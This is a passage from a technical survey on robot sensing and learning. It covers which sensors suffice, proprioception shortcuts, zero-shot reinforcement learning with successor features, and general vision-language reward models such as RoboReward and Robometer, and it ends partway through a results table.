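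For tasks with several steps, the method applies the same limit at each step, working backwards from the last. In one example, a robot moves along a row of five cells, with a goal in the middle and lava at the right-hand end. It starts in any cell except the lava, with equal probability. At each of five time steps it earns 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere, and it stays in the goal or the lava once there. Without any sensing, the robot can reach the goal from every starting cell by moving left, right and right again, which earns 3.425 on average. With a sensor that gives random readings, the computed limit is 3.5. Even perfect knowledge of the robot's position would raise the average only to 4.1, so a position sensor can't help much on this task.

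Designers can also use the limit to prove that a sensor is inadequate. In a simulation, a robot had to choose a path between six randomly placed obstacles. Majumdar and colleagues computed, with 95% confidence, that no controller could avoid collisions more than 79% of the time with a depth sensor that measured distance along five rays. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor avoided them about 86% of the time, so more training can't bring the five-ray robot up to that rate. The calculation requires a model of the sensor's errors and a short list of possible actions, and the designer has to repeat it for every task.

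### Sensors that are just good enough

Zhang and Shell (2020), in *Abstractions for computing all robotic sensors*, start from the task and search for every sensor that would suffice, including ones nobody has built. In their example, a robot must reach a charging station without falling down the stairs, but it doesn't know which of three places it is starting from. It can succeed with a camera that distinguishes red from grey, a simple distance sensor, or a short-range lidar, using a different plan for each. If the robot is allowed to bump into walls, it needs no sensor at all. The robot with the distance sensor can complete the task without ever finding out which of two places it started from.

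Their algorithm tracks the set of places where the robot could be. It works backwards from sets that contain only goals, and keeps every group of observations that can share a sensor reading while still letting some plan succeed. For a version of the charging problem with 11 possible observations, it kept 767 of the 2,047 possible groups. Any selection from these 767 that includes every observation at least once describes a sufficient sensor. The resulting list of sensors is very long and includes the equivalent of a GPS receiver and a bump sensor, along with many sensors that no known hardware could provide. The method has so far handled only small problems.

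A sensor for many tasks has to be on every task's list. The least informative sensors are the least likely to qualify, since they preserve only the distinctions that one task needs. A bump sensor can get the robot to its charger but can't help it find the red mug. The designer may still want to leave out a sensor for reasons that Blackwell's theorem doesn't cover, such as privacy. Zhang and Shell show how to extend the search to exclude sensors and plans that would let the robot learn too much.

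### When the robot has to learn what readings mean

Unlike Blackwell's ideal reasoner, a robot that learns from demonstrations doesn't know the prior or the probability of every reading in every state, and an extra input gives it more ways to fit the same data. Robots that learn by imitation usually receive camera images together with *proprioception*, measurements of their own joint angles or hand position. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares policies trained with and without proprioception and finds that including it can severely harm performance.

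The robots had to put a pen in a holder, lift a bottle off a step, put a lid on a teacup, fold a shirt, and fetch a bottle from a refrigerator. For the first three tasks, all 300 or so demonstrations per task used a table 80 cm high, with objects in a narrow range of positions. The tests changed the table's height or shifted objects sideways. For the shirt, they shifted the robot's arms instead. Removing proprioception raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% after sideways shifts. In the original layouts, policies with and without proprioception did almost equally well.

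The pen task shows what went wrong. The table gives successes out of 30.

| Proprioceptive input | 80 cm (training height) | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Included, with height readings shifted to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Included, with random noise of up to 5 cm in height | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Removed | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Removed, with two wide-angle cameras on the wrist | 30 | 30 | 29 |

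The policy had learned a shortcut, linking absolute hand positions to memorised movements. In the demonstrations, "close the hand at this height" and "close the hand around the pen" led to the same actions, so nothing in the data favoured the second rule. Shifting the height readings repaired the policy completely, which is strong evidence that these readings caused the failure. In the third row, noise made the robot more successful even though the sensor became less informative, because the shortcut was less reliable during training. Blackwell's theorem guarantees that an ideal reasoner would not benefit from such noise.

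Removing proprioceptive input worked only when the policy gave its commands as movements relative to the hand's current position and the cameras showed everything the task required. With absolute positions or joint angles as commands, the success rate in new layouts was zero even without proprioception. The same change in joint angles moves the hand differently when the arm starts in a different posture.

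An overhead camera caused a similar problem because its view changes when the table or the objects move, while a wrist camera moves with the hand. When the table was at 100 cm, the pen policy failed every time with the overhead camera and succeeded every time without it.

Removing an input is a hard prior, because the policy can no longer learn any rule that depends on it. That suits a task where a pen may be anywhere, but not one where the robot must return its hand to an exact spot it can't see. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a task of the second kind. They report that their vision-only policies can need retraining when the background changes, so removing one possible shortcut can leave the robot dependent on another, such as the background.

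### When the missing sensor is the problem

A robot can also learn a false rule because it lacks an input. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing*, Brouwer, Citron and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to reach into a crowded cabinet and retrieve a red object with a suction cup. The arm could almost never avoid contact, and an attempt failed if it pushed too hard for too long. Every version of the robot had a camera on its hand and measurements of its own position. Some also had touch sensors on the sides of the hand, an estimate of the overall force from the robot's joints, or both.

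Brouwer and colleagues trained four policies on the same 100 demonstrations: one with neither force sense, one with each sense alone, and one with both. They tested each policy on the same 40 new arrangements. Either sense made the robot faster and reduced failures from excessive force. The success rate with both senses was 80% higher, in relative terms, than with neither. They also counted how often the robot met a large force and then moved less than half a centimetre. This happened 412 times without force sensing and 22 times with both senses.

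The demonstrator could see the forces on a screen and reacted to them. A policy without those readings can only link the reactions to its other inputs. If a yellow box happened to be in the corner of the image when the demonstrator moved right to relieve pressure, the policy may learn to move right whenever a yellow box appears. The researchers suspect such false rules are why policies without both force senses ran out of time more often, although they didn't test this directly.

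These experiments are compatible because force helped cause the demonstrator's movements, so the robot needed it, whereas absolute height in the pen task only accompanied the right movements because the table never moved. The training data also differed, in that every cabinet arrangement was random, so the forces varied between demonstrations. A designer can often work out which inputs matter for one task, but the same sensor may be essential for one chore and misleading for another, or even switch between essential and misleading within a few seconds.

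### Teaching a policy when each sensor matters

*Sensing Which Modality Matters* (Yang, Romeres and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this. While a robot drives across a room, its head camera shows the way and its wrist cameras show only the floor. Unfamiliar objects in view of the wrist cameras can make the robot stop, although the head camera's view hasn't changed. Later, when the robot reaches into a shelf, a board may block the head camera, and the robot stops even though a wrist camera still shows the target.

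Their remedy gives each sensor a relevance score between 0 and 1 at every moment of the training data. A camera's score depends on how much of its image the task's objects fill, compared with the other cameras. A touch sensor's score depends on contact, or on how closely the reading resembles a target pattern. Training then adds two penalties. If a sensor's score is below 0.2, the first penalizes the policy when corrupting that sensor changes its action. If the score is above 0.5, the second penalizes the policy when corrupting all the other sensors changes its action. The first penalty grows as the score approaches 0, and the second grows as it approaches 1. Neither applies between the two thresholds.

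The table compares success rates for an ordinary policy and one trained with these penalties.

| Condition | Simulated handling tasks: ordinary | With penalties | Real two-armed robot: ordinary | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors intact | 12.5% | 16.4% | 70% | 80% |
| Irrelevant sensor corrupted | 9.4% | 16.5% | 52.5% | 90% |
| Only one relevant sensor intact | 2.8% | 6.1% | 25% | 72.5% |
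| Unfamiliar object in view | – | – | 30% | 85% |

Each figure for the real robot comes from only 40 trials, but most of the gains are too large to be due to chance. Switching off sensors at random during training, a common and simpler remedy, didn't work. In the simulated driving tasks with the wrist cameras corrupted, the success rate was 15.5% with both random switching and the ordinary policy, compared with 37.3% with the new penalties. The policy needs to learn which sensor to ignore at each moment, and random switching provides no information about that.

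In this method, people supply that information by naming the objects that matter for each task. For the real robots, the researchers also marked those objects by hand in images. The method therefore makes a broad suite safer by adding some specification for each task during training. Naming two objects takes little effort for a chore such as "put the can in the bin". Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't cover tasks where nobody can say in advance which signal is relevant, such as turning an object within the hand.

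### Adding a sensor later

A manufacturer can add sensors to the suite later. In *Multisensory Continual Learning*, Clark, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy on 1,271 demonstrations of 21 tasks, withholding the readings from force sensors in the gripper's fingers. They then gave the policy the readings and trained it on 434 demonstrations of new tasks, such as wiping a drawing off a vase. They kept mixing in the old demonstrations, a technique called *replay*, with a marker in place of the missing force readings. The policy also had to predict future images and forces, which encouraged it to connect force with vision.

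| Old task | Before training with force readings | After, with replay | After, without replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 8.5/15 | 12.5/15 | 0.5/15 |
| Insert a peg | 8/15 | 10/15 | 2/15 |
| Pick up and place objects | 5.5/10 | 6.5/10 | 5.5/10 |

Partial successes, such as partly wiped drawings, count as half points. The policy almost completely lost two of its old skills without replay, but with replay it improved on all three tasks, although nobody had collected new demonstrations of them.

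The force sensor may not account for all of these improvements. The new training also included 160 demonstrations of wiping a vase and 144 of inserting pegs, and the researchers didn't test the old tasks with a policy trained on those extra demonstrations but without force readings. They did make that comparison on the new tasks, where the sensor clearly helped. The policy with force readings wiped the vase in 11.5 of 15 trials, compared with 5 without them, and inserted the peg in 13 of 15, compared with 9. Picking and placing, which depends little on force, succeeded equally often either way.

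Adding a sensor later also requires the original training data, so a manufacturer that expects to add one has to keep that data. Clark and colleagues tested only one kind of sensor, on tabletop tasks.

### What to make standard

The robots in the proprioception experiments still had their position sensors, because the controller needed the hand's current position to carry out each relative movement. The researchers withheld the measurements only from the learned policy. A manufacturer can likewise fit a broad suite to every robot and decide separately which readings each policy receives. With eight sensors, specifying that choice takes at most eight bits per chore, far less than specifying a new robot design.

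The training data mostly determine whether every policy can safely receive every reading. If tables, lighting and object positions vary independently of the correct action, a shortcut based on them stops working during training, which discourages the policy from relying on it. The variation has to be wide enough, though. When Zhao and colleagues collected pen demonstrations at heights from 75 to 84 cm, the policy with proprioception still succeeded in only 12% of trials at 72 and 90 cm. The manufacturer should therefore test each policy with and without each sensor's readings, in layouts beyond the range of the demonstrations. If withholding a sensor's readings makes no difference in familiar kitchens but improves success in unfamiliar ones, that policy shouldn't receive them until the training data improve, though the sensor can stay on the robot.

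## Preparing an agent for reward functions not yet known

A robot with a good body and suitable sensors still has to learn how to behave. Learning usually starts when somebody supplies a reward function, and it starts again with every new one. The manufacturer could instead have the robot do most of its learning in advance, by practising without any reward. In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, this practice must prepare the agent to act well as soon as it receives a reward function. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, rule out both further training and planning at that point, because either would produce behaviour that the agent had not already prepared.

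The tasks share one environment and differ only in their reward. A robot that practised in one kitchen is therefore prepared for new chores there, but not necessarily for the same chores in a different kitchen.

### Successor features

Many zero-shot methods build on *successor features*, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced as a way to carry knowledge from one reward function to another. The designer first chooses d *features*, which are numbers that describe what happens at each step, such as whether a dish reached the cupboard or whether something broke. The method assumes that every reward is a weighted sum of these features:

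r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

Here φ₁ to φ_d are the features, and the weights w₁ to w_d define the task.

For each of its policies, the agent then learns to predict the total of each feature from then on if it takes action a in state s and follows that policy afterwards. It does this for every state and action, and discounts later features by a factor γ for each step. These d totals are the successor features, ψ(s, a). The agent can learn them without knowing any weights.

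When a task arrives, the agent multiplies each total by its weight and adds the results to get the expected future reward, ψ(s, a) · w. Suppose a fast policy puts away 10 dishes with 0.5 breakages on average, and a careful one puts away 6 dishes with no breakages. If the owner gives each dish 1 point and each breakage −4, the fast policy scores 8 and the careful one scores 6. If each breakage is worth −20 instead, the fast policy scores 0 and the careful one still scores 6. The robot can compare the policies under either set of weights without gathering more experience.

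The agent can combine its stored policies. At each step, it can look up the predicted reward for every action under every policy and take the action with the highest. For example, it might handle steel pans quickly and wine glasses carefully. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are exact, the combined policy is never worse than any of the stored ones.

They also limit how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. If the agent has solved a task whose weights are at distance D from the new ones, the loss is at most

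2 × (φ_max × D + ε) / (1 − γ)

where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector and ε the largest error in the predicted rewards. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1, exact predictions and D = 0.05, the loss is at most one point. If rewards are at most one point per step, the highest possible total is ten.

The number of solved tasks needed for this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features. For every weight vector of length one or less to be within 0.05 of a solved task, the agent needs at least 20³ = 8,000 solved tasks with three features, and at least about 10⁶⁵ with 50. *Universal successor features*, a later version, therefore use one network that takes the weights as input and generalises between tasks, but the guarantee then depends on how well the network generalises.

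In practice, a few tasks can be enough. Barreto and colleagues tested an agent on 250 navigation tasks in which it collected three kinds of objects, whose values changed from task to task. Its average return was more than double that of a method that reused old policies without successor features. The agent did well even when it had to learn the features from its first 20 tasks, using a form of Baxter's approach to shared features.

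In another experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach four targets also improved at reaching eight others. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the designers had already built in the locations of the test targets.

### What 50 numbers leave out

In an environment with 10,000 states, an arbitrary reward function is a list of 10,000 numbers. If the reward is a weighted sum of 50 features, the agent needs only the 50 weights. At four bits per number, that is 200 bits instead of 40,000. However, the agent can represent only rewards that are weighted sums of those features, and must approximate any others. If no feature distinguishes the owner's favourite mug from the other mugs, no choice of weights will make a robot treat it differently.

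Real owners' wishes are far more orderly than random noise, but noise shows how much an approximation can miss in an extreme case. Suppose the reward at every state is independent random noise with the same variance. The noise then varies equally in every direction of the 10,000-dimensional space of reward functions, so any 50 orthonormal features (unit length and at right angles to each other) capture on average 50/10,000, or 0.5%, of the variance. Capturing half of it would take 5,000 features.

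Captured variance also differs from achieved reward, because the agent only needs to find a good state to go to and doesn't need to know the reward everywhere. Suppose the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent can reach any state quickly and stay there. The table compares two sets of 50 features against full knowledge of the reward.

| What the agent knows about the reward | Variance captured | Average reward per step |
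|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |
| 50 features, each a random pattern over all states | 0.5% | 0.27 |
| 50 features, each giving the reward at one state | 0.5% | 2.25 |
| All 10,000 rewards | 100% | 3.85 |

With the features in the third row, the agent goes to the best of 50 states and earns 58% of the maximum, even though those features capture almost none of the reward function's variance. With the random patterns, which capture just as much variance, it earns only 7%.

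Conversely, features can capture nearly all the variance and still lead the agent to a poor choice. Suppose ordinary states have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one special state has a reward of 5. Features that fit every ordinary state perfectly but predict 0.5 for the special one capture about 98% of the variance. The agent then settles in an ordinary state and gets a reward of about 1 per step instead of 5.

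Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*. A behavioral foundation model is another name for an agent trained in this way. Most methods choose the weights by least squares, which minimises the average squared error and so favours the many ordinary states over the few excellent ones. Tu and colleagues prove that the lost return is at most the largest error in the reward multiplied by the total difference between how often the agent and an optimal agent visit each state. So if the agent visits each state as often as an optimal agent does, it loses no return, even when its estimate of the reward is wrong.

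The method starts from the least-squares weights and adjusts them to widen the gap between high-reward and low-reward states. It improved results on 42 of 45 simulated humanoid tasks with dense rewards and 18 of 20 other control tasks. On one maze with one type of feature, success rose from 48% to 67%, though it fell on a few mazes. The method doesn't retrain the agent, so some of the loss that might be blamed on the features comes from how the weights are calculated for each task.

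### The best features for unknown rewards

If the manufacturer doesn't know the owner's reward function, it has to choose features that work well on average over some prior. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, shows that the same features are best for three such priors. The first gives independent random rewards to every state and action, the second rewards a single random goal, and the third scatters rewards of random size and sign over several random places.

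They are the reward functions for which, relative to their size, the choice of action matters most. For an agent that cares about the distant future, in an environment without randomness, these rewards vary over long distances, such as from one end of the house to the other. For an agent that cares only about the next step, they vary between the actions available at the same moment.

The three answers agree because of a simplifying assumption. The agent receives a penalty for departing from a *reference policy*, such as the behaviour that produced its training data, and the penalty is large enough to keep the agent close to that policy. Under this assumption, the calculation depends only on the average product of the rewards at each pair of places. For independent noise and for a single goal, that average is zero whenever the two places differ. Scattered rewards can add a constant, but this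 doesn't change the best features.

The assumption also makes the result less useful, because a larger penalty makes the result more accurate but reduces what the agent can gain from any features. Ollivier replies that an agent trained on a fixed dataset shouldn't stray far from it anyway, which is reasonable for a robot that could break things. The paper offers no algorithm for learning the best features. These features differ in general from *Laplacian eigenfunctions*, a popular choice that also captures long-range variation, but the two are close, which may explain why the eigenfunctions work well.

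The same paper proves a more general version of the 0.5% illustration. The *Bellman gap*, a standard measure of error in reinforcement learning, is the difference between a predicted value and the reward plus the next predicted value. The squared gap, averaged over random or goal-reaching rewards, depends only on the number of features. With 10,000 state–action pairs and 50 features, it is 9,950 out of 10,000 whichever features the designer picks, so minimising it cannot identify the good ones.

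### Optimising the expected return directly

A second paper, *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025), drops the reference policy. Designers had usually trained zero-shot agents on an indirect objective because they didn't know which tasks would come up. The paper shows that designers can optimise the average return directly for several broad priors.

Because 50 weights can't distinguish all reward functions, many rewards share the same weights and so the same policy. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so the best policy for such a group is the optimal one for the group's average reward. When rewards are independent noise (*white noise*), that average is exactly the weighted sum of features that successor features use. The standard method therefore has an implicit white-noise prior.

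The average return then becomes

1/(1 − γ) × the average of φ(s) · z

where z is a random set of weights and s is a state visited by the policy for z. The agent draws z, improves the policy for the reward φ · z, estimates which states this policy visits, and changes the features to raise φ · z at those states. It never has to generate a complete noise reward, which would be impossible in a continuous environment. This procedure is almost identical to VISR, an earlier method whose designers wanted diverse skills and made no reference to average return.

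Awkwardly, it can also concentrate features in a few places, because raising a feature where the agent already goes makes the agent go there more. Ollivier analyses the simplest case, with one feature and an agent that can jump to any state. The best feature is zero everywhere except at two states, where it has opposite signs. The agent checks which of the two has the higher reward, goes there and stays. With the noise in the earlier table, it earns 0.56 per step on average, whereas with a random pattern over all 10,000 states it would earn about 0.03.

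A prior that makes neighbouring states have similar rewards only moves the two states further apart, since checking two neighbours would give nearly the same answer twice. Goal-reaching rewards have the opposite effect, because a feature that is zero almost everywhere would miss almost every goal. The agreement between priors in the first paper therefore no longer holds once the agent can go straight to one state and stay there.

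Narrow features are correct for dense random rewards, so a manufacturer that dislikes them has chosen the wrong prior for its customers. Ollivier suggests mixing priors, which is easy because training can alternate between them, but says it is unclear how much this helps. Another option is to penalise differences in return between tasks, so that the agent gambles less on where the best reward is.

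### What a "non-informative" prior assumes

Ollivier calls these priors non-informative because they favour no particular kind of task. The earlier formula for the average saving implies that no prior can save bits when every reward function is equally likely. The agent still benefits from its practice because it learns how the environment works, which is the same for every reward function.

The priors still make assumptions. Under the white-noise prior, the rewards at two neighbouring spots on a shelf are unrelated. The goal-reaching prior draws its goals from the training data, so a drawer that the robot opened in one step out of 10,000 is the goal once in 10,000 tasks, and a drawer it never opened is never the goal. The designer also decides what counts as a state. If the state doesn't record how long the milk has been out of the fridge, no reward in any of these priors can depend on that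 time.

All of them also assume that the agent knows the reward exactly when the task begins. Each policy is optimal for one reward, and the agent neither hedges against being wrong about that reward nor collects more information about it. A robot that has misunderstood what its owner wants will therefore pursue the wrong goal just as it would the right one.

### The geometry of skills

A manufacturer can also prepare an agent for the worst case instead of choosing a prior over rewards. The agent can start by learning a set of *skills*, policies that lead to recognisably different states. Training usually maximises the mutual information between the skill and the states it visits, which resembles the score that TAME used to select bodies. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) ask whether such skills are optimal in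 any sense.

Their argument represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the shares of time the agent spends in each state. With three states, the possible points form a triangle, and each corner represents spending all the time in one state. The agent may not be able to reach every point, but it can always mix two policies, so the points it can reach form a solid shape with flat sides and corners. A reward function that depends only on the state is a direction in this space. The best policy is the one furthest in that direction, and at least one corner of this shape is always among the furthest points. Every corner of the shape is also the best policy for some reward function.

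An agent prepared for every reward would therefore need a skill at every corner. Maximising mutual information puts all the skills at corners, because it favours policies far from the average of the skills. But every skill it keeps must be equally far from that average. Barring coincidences, there can then be at most as many distinct skills as states, and asking for more only produces duplicates. The number of corners can be as high as the number of actions raised to the number of states. With ten states and four actions, that is at most ten skills for up to 1,048,576 corners, so even the best skill for a new reward will often be worse than the optimal policy.

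The average of the skills is more useful. Choosing skills that are as far as possible from their average also makes the greatest distance from that average to any achievable policy as small as possible. The average is then like the centre of the smallest circle that encloses several towns. Distance here is relative entropy, measured in bits.

Eysenbach and colleagues then imagine an adversary who sees the agent's starting point and chooses the reward. The agent's loss is the reward it fails to earn plus the relative entropy between its new policy's visits and the starting point. If the rewards are large enough, the loss is smaller when the agent moves all the way to the best corner than when it gives up any reward. The adversary therefore does the most harm by choosing a reward whose best corner is furthest from the starting point, and the best starting point is the average of the skills.

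Suppose a robot can spend all its time in any of three rooms. Each skill is staying in one room, and the average of the three skills gives each room a third of the time. Changing from that average to staying in any one room takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. If the robot instead starts with 98% of its time in the kitchen and 1% in each of the other rooms, the change takes almost 0 bits when the kitchen is best, but 6.6 bits when the adversary picks the bedroom.

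The result depends on this way of penalising adaptation, which assumes that the agent already knows how to change its behaviour to move directly from one pattern of visits to another. A real agent adjusts the parameters of a network and has to explore to find out what each adjustment does. Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation idealised, and the best starting point under that model may be a poor one for ordinary training. Preparing for an adversary also sacrifices some performance on common chores, which makes it a poor choice if the owner's wishes are fairly predictable.

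### Where each method keeps its prior

A zero-shot agent still has assumptions about its tasks, though the name can suggest otherwise. Di Ventura and colleagues' framework makes these assumptions easier to find by separating methods that learn without any reward from *pseudo reward-free* methods, which practise on made-up rewards. The table lists seven methods from their survey and where each one's assumptions enter.

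| Method | What the agent prepares | Where the prior is |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned learning | A policy for every goal | Every task is to reach one state |
| Hilbert representations | A map in which distance stands for travel time | Practice rewards for moving in some direction on the map |
| Functional reward encoding | A policy for each compressed description of a reward | The mix of practice rewards: goals, linear functions and random neural networks |
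| Successor features with stored policies | Feature predictions for each policy | The features and the stored policies |
| Universal successor features | Feature predictions for any weights | The features and the weights used in practice |
| Forward–backward representations | Two sets of vectors that together predict future states | The length of the vectors and the tasks used in practice |
| Proto successor measures | Building blocks for patterns of visits | The policies used in practice |

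Even learning the features can require choosing a class of policies or rewards beforehand. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that methods based on Bellman's equation must do this.

Touati and Ollivier proposed forward–backward representations in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) and proved that an exact representation gives the optimal policy for any reward. But Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that exactness requires vectors at least as long as the number of state–action pairs. With 10,000 states and four actions, that is 40,000 numbers, more than the reward function itself contains. If the designer chooses shorter vectors, the predicted values for some rewards can be arbitrarily wrong, and training determines which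 rewards are affected.

Zheng and colleagues had more success with a less ambitious version, which predicts future states only for the policy that produced the data and then improves on that policy once for each new reward. The resulting behaviour is not guaranteed to be optimal, but the method raised zero-shot performance by 24% on average across ten simulated domains, apparently because it is much easier to learn.

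Di Ventura and colleagues also measured how reducing one source of error can increase another. They distinguish errors in representing the reward, in finding the right policy, and in learning the predictions. In a grid of four rooms with 104 states, adding features eventually eliminated the reward error of universal successor features but made their predictions less accurate. Forward–backward representations had no reward error, and their largest error was in finding the policy. The total errors were similar, which the paper describes as "no free lunch". This result comes from one small grid with rewards centred on a goal and does not follow from the no-free-lunch theorems.

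### What the owner still has to supply

Fifty weights are far fewer than 10,000 rewards, but owners don't think in features, so they can't just state the weights. Most methods calculate them from a set of states with known rewards. If a formula defines the task, a computer can produce that set without any work from the owner. If the reward exists only in the owner's judgement, somebody has to rate the states, and determining 50 unrelated weights takes at least 50 ratings even when the features fit perfectly.

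Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, points out that the agent can't have such a set in advance when the reward comes from direct user feedback. It has to act, see how the user responds and revise its weights, so the task again requires exploration. Bagot proposes exploring with the prepared policies, so that the agent chooses among whole behaviours rather than single movements. This should reduce the number of responses it needs, but the robot will sometimes have to do the wrong thing to get a response. A reward model that reads language and video could rate the states instead, provided its ratings match the owner's.

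## Using one general reward model in place of a reward for each task

A robot's owner can say "put the mug on the shelf" but would struggle to write that goal as code or to rate hundreds of states. A *general reward model* does the rating instead. Given a video of the robot and the instruction, it scores the robot's progress. The manufacturer trains the model once, on many robots and tasks. Each new chore then requires a one-sentence instruction and some checking that the scores are right.

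### From a sentence to a reward

In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why so many of these models score progress and not just success. A robot that is new to a long chore hardly ever finishes it, so it learns very little from a signal that comes only with success. A progress score rises when the robot picks up a mug and falls when the robot drops it. But progress is harder to judge than success. A mug on a table could be the start of "put the mug away" or the end of "get the mug out", and a single picture can't show whether the robot has already rinsed the mug.

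The simplest way to use the score in reinforcement learning is as the reward at every step. Another way is to reward changes in the score. If the score goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.4, the robot receives rewards of 0.3 and then -0.1, so it gets no reward for staying at a nearly finished stage of a chore. The model can also end an attempt when it detects success, so people only have to reset the scene.

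### Making failures out of successes

A reward model has to recognise failure, but most robot recordings show successes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure and partial success by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a complete success if that was the instruction, a partial success if the instruction was "place the pepper on the shelf", and a failure if it was "clean the pot". They also cut successful videos short. Language models wrote the new instructions and rejected examples whose grades, from 1 to 5, didn't fit the video. These methods produced most of the 45,072 training examples, and the rest came from real trials that people had scored.

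Adding the invented failures reduced the average error of the smaller of the two RoboReward models from 1.45 grades to 0.85 across the benchmark. On recordings from the one robot platform that had plenty of natural failures, the error was about 0.8 with or without the invented ones, so a designer who tested only on that platform would not have seen that they were needed.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) trains a general reward model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. A frame halfway through a successful recording gets a progress label of 0.5. Failed attempts have no progress labels, because the robot may make progress and then lose it, so the model also learns from comparisons between whole recordings. It is trained to rank a success above a failure, the right task above a different one, and a normal video above one that partly runs backwards.

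To test this, Liang and colleagues had the model rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. The ranking score ranges from −1 (every pair in the wrong order) to 1 (every pair in the right order). A model trained on progress labels alone scored 0.31 on new scenes. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64.

### Accuracy by task and by robot

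Lee and colleagues compared 22 vision-language models, which take in images and text, on 2,831 examples that people had checked. The examples cover 14 types of robot, and none of their task descriptions appear in the training data. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67 grades, followed by GPT-5 mini with 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google built for robotics, had an average error of 0.91.

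These averages hide large differences between datasets. The best model's error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks, but 1.39 on a two-armed robot handling towels. Compared with the model it was trained from, training on robot data lowered the error on 19 of the 23 datasets, left it unchanged on one and raised it on three. The largest rise, from 0.70 to 1.20, was on tasks such as setting a table or making coffee, where a general model, Gemini 3 Flash, had an error of only 0.10. Like the priors in earlier sections, the robot training helped on most tasks and hurt on a few. The two datasets with the largest rises had each supplied fewer than 170 training examples, but the model improved greatly on another that had supplied only 97.

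Robometer's ranking score also varied across robots, from 0.48 on a pair of small Koch arms to 0.87 on the SO-101 arm. The SO-101 was not in its training data, so Robometer can rank well on an unfamiliar robot. But each robot had its own tasks and scenes, so we can't tell how much of the variation is due to the robot.

Performance also varied by task. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to detect failures in 100 recordings of seven tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed failures and false alarms, it scored 0.94 for moving a banana but only 0.58 for folding a towel.

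The errors can be crude. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, Gemini Robotics-ER gave a robot 5 out of 5 even though it failed to grip a drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut. In another, the robot opened the drawer but got 2. When the researchers prompted the model to describe the first video, its output described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. The model seems to have filled in what usually happens when a robot reaches for a drawer.

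### Compared with a reward for the single task

A fairer test of a general reward model compares how well a robot learns from it with how well the robot learns from a reward supplied for that one task. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with rewards from either the larger RoboReward model or a person who judged every attempt. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared their own reward model in simulation with the simulator's built-in reward, which has access to the exact state of every object. Their model had learned to estimate progress from the order of frames in 24 collections of video.

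| Tasks | Success before | General reward model | Success with it | Success with the task's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | RoboReward 8B | 50% | 75% |
| Pull out a drawer | 10% | RoboReward 8B | 80% | 90% |
| Long simulated tasks | 55.6% | Wu and colleagues' model | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Same | 55.6% | Robometer | 57.4% | 60.7% |
| Same | 55.6% | RoboReward 8B | 53.4% | 60.7% |

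In the first three rows, the general model produced 64%, 88% and 65% of the improvement that the task's own reward did. A general reward model can also leave a robot slightly worse than it was, as in the last row. The experiments were small. The first two rows use 20 trials per reward, and in simulation the researchers trained only one policy with each reward, so the ranking of the general models could change if the experiments were repeated.

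A reward model that scores failed attempts too highly can teach the wrong behaviour. Liang and colleagues trained a robot to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. Success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with the smaller RoboReward model, which often gave the maximum reward when the robot had picked up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

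Extra training on one domain still helps a great deal. On a collection of robot failures and corrections, Robometer's ranking score rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after training on about 11,000 recordings from that collection. The vision-language model that Robometer was built on reached only 0.10 with the same extra training, so the specialist needed the general reward model as its starting point.

### A reward model with no robot training

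*D&A*, short for "describe and assess" (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026), uses an ordinary vision-language model with no robot training. A model that is given the robot's task tends to judge that the robot is doing it, and the method is meant to prevent this kind of overly favorable grading, which the shut drawer received.

D&A therefore describes the video and scores it in separate steps. It first lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones. The model then describes each frame without access to the instruction. Next, it receives the instruction and the description, writes down what the finished task would look like, and scores each frame against that. Without the list of objects, the model may leave out the one book or cup that the instruction mentions, because it describes the frames before it receives the instruction.

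The table compares D&A with the two trained models and with simply asking for a score. The first column of figures gives the average error on Lee and colleagues' benchmark. The second gives the ranking score on Memmel and colleagues' own benchmark, which consists of 54 videos of tasks such as building a tower of five blocks.

| Method | Error in grades (lower is better) | Ranking score (higher is better) |
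|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, asked directly | 0.92 | 0.44 |
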